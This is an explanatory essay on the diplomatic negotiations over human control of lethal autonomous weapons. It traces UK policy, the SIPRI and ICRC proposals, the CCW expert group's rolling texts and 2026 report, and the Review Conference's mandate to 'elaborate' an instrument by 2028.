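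In 2013 Article 36 warned that a British promise of human control would be empty if setting parameters counted as control. The ministry now said that it could count. This was more candid than the earlier promise, but it required less of the operator, who might have nothing to do once the weapon was active. The commander would have to set the right parameters in advance.

The policy also opposed systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", applying "meaningful" to involvement rather than control. The government later told a parliamentary committee that meaningful human control was "exercised through context-appropriate human involvement", according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*. The government also said that using a definition of these weapons as the starting point for a new legal ban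 would threaten British defence interests.

In *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, the British campaign group Article 36 welcomed the government's acceptance that there was a line machines should not cross, but said the policy lacked detail. In August 2022 the government proposed a manual on law and good practice in the United Kingdom's *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document on the application of International Humanitarian Law* (2022), but the outline listed what degrees of human control are necessary among the questions still to be answered.

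### Limits that a commander can set

By then, SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had proposed a more concrete answer. They held a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019 and published the results a year later in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020). The report argued that these weapons are hard to control because something in the surroundings triggers them, so the user does not know exactly what they will strike, when or where. It concluded that users need reasonable certainty about a weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and must exercise judgement and intent in each specific attack. It therefore treated judgement as part of control, and proposed three kinds of measure to secure both.

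Some measures limit the weapon itself. Designers and users can restrict its targets, area, running time and explosive effect, and can make it shut down or destroy itself if it leaves its boundaries. Restricting a munition to radars is safer than letting it attack any vehicle. But a target's technical profile cannot show that an object or person has gained legal protection, so Boulanin and colleagues did not consider profiles sufficient on their own. They suggested that users could also program no-strike areas around schools and hospitals. If someone had marked the hospital in the radar example, this could have protected the patients even with nobody monitoring the weapon.

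Other measures control the surroundings. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and keep civilian ships out of it, and an army can put up fences and warning signs. Keeping civilians out is much harder in a town. With these measures in place, the commander must still judge distinction, proportionality and precautions.

The remaining measures let a person supervise and intervene. The supervisor needs constant awareness of the situation, a working communication link and enough time to act. The delay between an order and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, and a longer delay means less direct control. People also concentrate less well when supervising a machine than when operating it. Boulanin and colleagues noted that a supposedly remote-controlled weapon may in effect be autonomous if the operator approves the machine's targets without assessing them.

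They argued that users need to combine the three kinds of measure in all foreseeable situations, in proportions that depend on the context. Human involvement at an earlier stage, such as design or testing, cannot replace control at the point of use. That rules out Israel's position. Britain's reliance on parameters could be enough for a ship's defences if the crew sets the parameters for the situation at hand, but not if it relies on old factory settings.

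The ICRC (2022) proposed turning these measures into international limits. Its proposal would confine the permitted weapons to certain types of target, such as objects that are military by nature, and limit their duration, area and scale of use so that humans can judge and control a specific attack. It would also restrict them to situations without civilians and require that humans supervise them and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. An officer can check a two-hour limit far more easily than whether control is "meaningful". But the ICRC gave no maximum number of hours or square kilometres, so Moyes's question about how large one attack may be remained open.

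### How the compromise entered the rolling text

In 2023 the parties told the GGE to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as UNODA records. The result could therefore be a treaty or something weaker. The chair collected provisional wording in successive drafts called the rolling text.

The draft of 8 November 2024 already contained the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and would have prohibited the use of LAWS that operate without such control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The phrase included both camps' preferred nouns and the adjective Britain had used since 2022. Article 36 noted in *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* that an early draft combined a positive obligation to ensure control with a prohibition.

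At the GGE's session in March 2025, most delegations that discussed the phrase wanted to keep it or something similar, while others wanted to delete it. *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice* (Varella, 2025) describes one of the group's most thorough debates in years. The US delegation argued that if a computer's battlefield decision saves lives, using the computer is more ethical than letting civilians die. It urged states not to favour "the dumb weapons of the past". Varella, who writes for the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, replied that drones had come with similar promises of precision and had caused thousands of civilian casualties. Both arguments concern how well a weapon performs, but a commander may not know what even a very accurate weapon will attack.

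By May the phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with "judgement" now before "control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement CCW Group Governmental Experts Online Consultations* (2025) describes a background paper on the phrase that the chair circulated that month. The chair asked whether control had to be direct, or whether indirect control could sometimes suffice, including control exercised before the weapon selects a target. The paper implied that a kill switch was direct control and that parameters set in advance were indirect control, which would only be as good as the parameters. It treated control solely as a way of complying with IHL, without considering human rights law or ethics.

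Human Rights Watch agreed that absolute human control was unnecessary, but replied that a kill switch is useful only if the operator has time to press it, and that somebody must assess proportionality at the time of the attack. It also objected to how the paper used context. A commander who cannot exercise enough control over a weapon in a city should not use it there, but the term "context-appropriate" could support settling for less control because a city makes it difficult.

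### The text of 18 December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) records provisional consensus, with the reservation that nothing is agreed until everything is. Diplomats put square brackets around unsettled wording, and the only pair in this draft encloses the opening words of the definition, which limit it to the scope of the CCW and the purpose of the draft's elements. None of the provisions on human control are in brackets.

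Those provisions cover only weapons that meet the definition, which requires a weapon to identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in these tasks. A weapon can meet it even if an operator set the target parameters beforehand. If an operator has to approve each target, however, the weapon probably falls outside the definition, and the text sets no standard for how carefully the operator must decide. A weapon could therefore be exempt from the rules altogether even if its operator accepts every recommendation.

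Box III, the part with the prohibitions and restrictions, contains most of the provisions on control. Paragraph 6 says that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law. Paragraph 7 lists five measures by which states "should" ensure it, though they may use others as well:

- **A.** A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. States also give "due regard" to ethics. The paragraph does not say when the human must make the assessment, so a commander might do it only before launch.
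- **B.** The people responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. The means include limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements it can undertake by itself. These are close to the ICRC's limits, again without numbers.
- **C.** The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. This is mostly a task for designers, who would have to decide which changes are significant.
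- **D.** Somebody can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a weapon that nobody can call back is acceptable if it has a suitable timer.
- **E.** States limit the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". Read literally, this would rule out attacks on people, but it is only a recommendation.

Under paragraph 8, states "must" take all of this into account in design, development and use. A designer can still consider a measure and reject it, even though "must" sounds firmer than "should".

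Under Box IV, states should ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life cycle. They should test weapons in realistic simulations, train commanders and operators, and prevent automation bias "as much as possible". Box V is stricter about responsibility. States "must" ensure individual accountability, including through a chain of human command and control, as in principle (d) of 2019. They "should" also provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training.

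The new draft no longer contained the prohibition from November 2024. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the draft did not clearly ban weapons that inherently lack human control. It also wanted the GGE to restore a deleted requirement that effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". By then, Human Rights Watch was willing to accept either "meaningful human control" or the compromise phrase, as long as the ban was explicit. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some observers also wanted the text to say that humans must always keep judgement and control over the critical functions.

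Paragraph 2 of Box III comes closest to such a ban. It prohibits using a weapon if users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires in the circumstances. If the loitering munition in the radar example destroys itself after two hours, its commander can satisfy most of paragraph 7 without being able to recall it. But if she knows that the enemy moves its radars and that there is a hospital in the area, paragraph 2 may well forbid the mission. That result depends on her ability to anticipate the harm, and the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" contributes little to it.

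### The call for negotiations

On 5 September 2025, before the December revision, 42 states declared that the draft elements were ready for formal negotiation. They were 39 parties to the CCW and three observers, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Brazil led the group, which included France, Germany and 14 other NATO members.

A written version followed in November in Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025), this time on behalf of 42 parties and two observers. These states called the text a work in progress but a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument, and saw "growing convergence" around context-appropriate human judgement and control. They believed negotiators could deal with any remaining differences.

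The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Britain did not sign either version. Britain's absence annoyed Article 36, because in May Britain had helped lead a joint statement calling the CCW the world's best chance of progress on these weapons. Eleven states that did not join the call for negotiations sponsored a separate set of draft articles with measures "on the basis of" IHL, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. They were Australia, Britain, Canada, Czechia, Estonia, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, South Korea and the United States.

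Russia had argued in March that a "lethal" weapon must at least be able to end lives, and that damage to objects alone did not meet the definition. Varella reported that the United States, Israel, South Korea and Singapore also favoured restrictive readings of "lethal". Under the narrowest reading, a munition designed only to destroy radars might not be covered, and in that case its commander would not have to exercise the judgement and control set out in Box III. The December draft ruled out that reading by including weapons that only damage or destroy objects.

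A state could accept the wording on human control and still oppose a treaty containing it. Article 36 thought it possible, "bordering on likely", that Russia, the United States or others would veto negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument. The CCW decides by consensus, and the signatories made up only about a third of its parties.

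## What states agreed and failed to agree in 2026

The GGE's mandate ran out in 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, turned the rolling text into a draft final report and circulated it on 7 July, according to UNODA (2026). The group had one more week of meetings, from 31 August to 4 September, to adopt it by consensus. The parties would then decide at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November whether to start negotiating a treaty.

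### The July draft

Paragraph 36 of the draft required human judgement and control over LAWS and listed measures for securing it in subparagraphs (a) to (d). Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the GGE on 1 September, summarises them:

- A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a human can assess whether its use meets legal obligations and ethical considerations.
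- Users restrict the type of target, the time, space and scale of the operation, and the number of engagements.
- Only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters.
- Users can deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

These closely follow four of the five measures in the December 2025 rolling text. A commander has the most to do under the restrictions on targets, time and space, because she has to choose the settings before launch.

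The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep all four, because they set out how militaries can put human judgement and control into practice. It also called for keeping two provisions that supported them. Paragraph 32 kept the December draft's ban on using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. Paragraph 39(c) called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Users' ability to comply with paragraph 32 depended on designers following paragraph 39(c), because a commander can hardly anticipate what an unpredictable weapon will do.

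The ICRC considered the draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations but thought a treaty would need two more rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would restore a limit from earlier drafts, allowing the weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank does not change status as easily as a civilian bus, which becomes a lawful target when an army uses it to carry troops but may return to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The ICRC's list of military objects also includes military radars, so this limit would not have protected the hospital in the radar example.

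States disagreed about whether every measure was required. According to an automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC argued that all of them were needed, though the details would vary. It said the measures were already a bare minimum, since they set no maximum area or duration and some required only that a user be *able* to do something. Canada replied that they were not cumulative obligations and that states should choose among them according to circumstances. On Canada's reading, a commander who has set a time limit might not need any means of calling the weapon back.

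### Moving the word "human"

During the September session, in den Bosch proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", which left "human" modifying only "judgement".

Israel welcomed the change. It had objected to the old phrase because readers might take it to mean that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. As in 2014, it argued that people can exercise judgement at earlier stages, such as design and mission planning. Britain also supported the change, and argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the wider set of controls an armed force uses to comply with the law. Greece preferred the old phrase but accepted the new one for nearly the opposite reason: it thought the words made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch asked the chair to attach "human" to both nouns.

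Under the old wording, a timer or a programmed boundary is a tool that helps a person keep control, whereas the new wording could allow the timer itself to be the control if a person has judged it adequate. Much of a commander's work would then move to before launch, and an operator might have nothing to do afterwards.

The rest of the chair's paragraph could narrow this difference. Bangladesh's comments indicate that the chair's rewrite also referred to human beings exercising control "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh feared that "indirectly" would let human involvement become remote or procedural, and wanted people to judge the circumstances in which force is actually applied.

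Ireland suggested edits on the link between human judgement and control. New Zealand was concerned that compliance might stop at the commander's decision instead of extending to the action that follows. Singapore objected to a proposed requirement that humans keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. It gave the example of an air defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene meaningfully. This is a good argument against applying the requirement to every weapon, but a much weaker one against applying it to a munition that circles for two hours, during which somebody could learn that a radar has moved and cancel the attack.

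The ICRC took a position between the two camps. It agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but said that humans must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. A ship's crew could do this by keeping civilian traffic out of range. The commander in the radar example would find it harder, because a timer limits how long the munition can strike but has no effect on what is next to its target.

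The adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, seems to keep the new word order. Turkey used it in a statement on the last day, and in den Bosch used it when he presented the report the following week. Human Rights Watch, however, wrote "human control and judgment" in its summary of the result, the wording it had argued for.

### What the final text lost

In den Bosch made one large cut himself when he circulated a revised draft on 3 September without the former paragraph 34, which dealt with manufacturing and related matters. Under the corresponding provision in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), states were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that cannot be used lawfully, though they could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. In another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained that some delegations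 rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss. Without the paragraph, the report concentrates on how a military uses a weapon and does less to restrain a state that builds or sells one nobody could control.

Switzerland called the revised draft a possible landing zone and warned against diluting it further. Delegations then spent Friday 4 September doing so. That evening in den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the session ended in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch lists the main deletions, each of which affects control differently:

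- Predictability and reliability. A commander's forecast of an attack is only as good as the weapon's behaviour. Designers no longer have an explicit standard to meet here, although the report still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances, according to in den Bosch.
- Explainability and traceability. These matter most after something goes wrong, when investigators need to know why the weapon chose a target and who could have prevented it. They also help an operator notice a fault before the next mission.
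- Ethical considerations. The people who assess an attack now have to ask only whether it is lawful. Article 36's original case for human control rested on a moral objection to machines applying force without it, and that objection has no place in the report.
- Design and development. An operator cannot use a cancel button that nobody built. The report still contains measures for various stages of a weapon's life, and legal reviews remain, but the link between an engineer's choices and a commander's control is weaker.

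Human Rights Watch also says the text now covers only IHL rather than international law generally. In den Bosch described the standard slightly more broadly, as international law applicable in armed conflict, a phrase that follows the CCW's preamble. On either description, the report barely addresses police use of such weapons in peacetime.

The Washington Post attributed the cuts to the United States and Russia. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays the Post's story, the two delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. Each delegation brought about ten legal experts, nearly double the number from many other countries. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and neither government responded to its questions.

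Other accounts support most of this. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. But the two governments were not responsible for every weakness in the text, since In den Bosch had already removed the manufacturing paragraph, and the limit to objects that are military by nature had disappeared before the July draft.

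The Post claims that the two delegations removed a requirement for humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch mentions no such requirement in its summary of paragraph 36 or in its list of deletions. A duty to review every target would also fit badly in a document about weapons that select targets without an operator's intervention. The Post may be describing subparagraph (a), under which a human assesses whether the use of the weapon is lawful. A commander could make that assessment once, before launch, without seeing the individual targets. The story therefore doesn't show that states had nearly agreed to require human approval of each target.

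### Which weapons the report covers

The control requirement applies only to weapons that fit the report's definition. Paragraph 25 describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operating the system. It adds that the engagement happens "in a way that results in loss of life". The December draft had expressly included weapons that only damage or destroy objects, so the loss-of-life wording looks like a concession to states that wanted a narrow reading of "lethal".

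In den Bosch tried to limit the concession. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that the test is what a system can do, and that the group had declined to base it on the system's purpose or primary function. A munition built to destroy radars would therefore count if it could kill, even if the radar site were empty.

He also clarified that the exception for a "specific group of targets" covers a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of target and the weapon chooses among its members, the weapon is still a LAWS. The loitering munition in the radar example is therefore not exempt, because its commander chose "enemy radars" and the munition chose which ones to hit. The Pentagon's 2023 directive makes almost the same distinction.

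Networks are harder to classify. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which excluded equipment that a weapon does not need to work. The phrase "operating together" is looser. One sensor might spot a possible target, a separate program confirm it and a third machine fire, and the combination could change from one attack to the next. Sari points out that it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination forms the weapon system. A commander would then struggle to say what she was supposed to control, and the engineers who built the sensor might not know that it was part of a weapon.

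### What governments think they agreed to

Turkey put its interpretation on record just before the report was adopted. In its view, the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It read "must" as referring only to obligations each state already has. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the treaty behind Moyes's argument that people must judge each attack. It added that accepting the text did not mean accepting that the rules were customary law, and that the GGE's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

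The following week, at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, Russia's delegate called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL but said that states should decide its specific forms and methods. He saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions (transcript, United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Leaving that decision to states allows a government to count almost anything as control, including the original programming, as Crootof's imaginary State Z does.

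Austria told the same meeting that the report was well below its expectations but still a solid basis for a treaty. It added that another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle nothing. Human Rights Watch agreed that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

All these states had joined the same consensus, and the report does not resolve their disagreement. Turkey has the better case on the text's present legal force. France and Portugal supported the text but stressed that it was not a treaty, and the GGE recommended only that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice" to later discussions. But Turkey's interpretation does not settle what IHL already requires. If the ICRC is right that existing law obliges users to control a weapon's effects in each attack, a standard that adds nothing to IHL could still prohibit the mission in the radar example. Russia's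 position is harder to reconcile with IHL, because a state's freedom to choose its methods does not excuse it if those methods fail to protect civilians.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Support for a treaty grew quickly. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations after the September session, up from 42 a year earlier. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. By the middle of the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots had raised its count of states supporting a binding instrument to 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

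States had two timetables to choose from. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed holding 25 days of negotiations and producing a draft protocol, a binding addition to the CCW, in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, reported Schialer's suggestion in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

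The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. A clear majority backed the proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets. Someone had offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

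On Friday afternoon the draft on the screen referred to a "framework protocol", although few delegates seemed to know what that was. Overnight the wording changed to a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the prohibitions and restrictions, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

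The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The choice of verb probably matters less than the other losses, because diplomats can elaborate a treaty. But the mandate does not require the instrument to be a treaty or to forbid anything. The conference left the GGE to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). The GGE also works by consensus, so any party that opposes a binding instrument can block a recommendation for one.

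The GGE had asked the conference to endorse its set of elements. Neither Løvold's account nor the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) mentions an endorsement, and Løvold says the planned instrument has no clear content. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere. In den Bosch had told Reuters reporter Le Poidevin in March that some countries might break away if the CCW could not agree.

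For now, commanders have no new international rule to follow, so national policy matters more. The Pentagon had not released its revised directive by late September, according to IANS.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

The Associated Press reported that activists say drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not widely. Whether some drones used in Ukraine fit that description depends on what "independently" means. Jamming there often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so some drones carry software that steers them over the last stretch to a target the pilot has already picked. Nobody is flying such a drone when it hits, and the pilot may be unable to call it back.

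Under paragraph 25 this drone would probably not be a LAWS, because a person selected the target. It may also satisfy Article 36's standard, if the pilot knew enough about the target and its surroundings and the drone struck within moments. If the pilot instead sends a drone to search an area and attack any armoured vehicle it finds, the GGE's definition applies and Article 36's questions about area and time become much harder to answer. The two drones could look identical from the ground, and an investigator would need the mission settings or software logs to tell which kind of attack took place.
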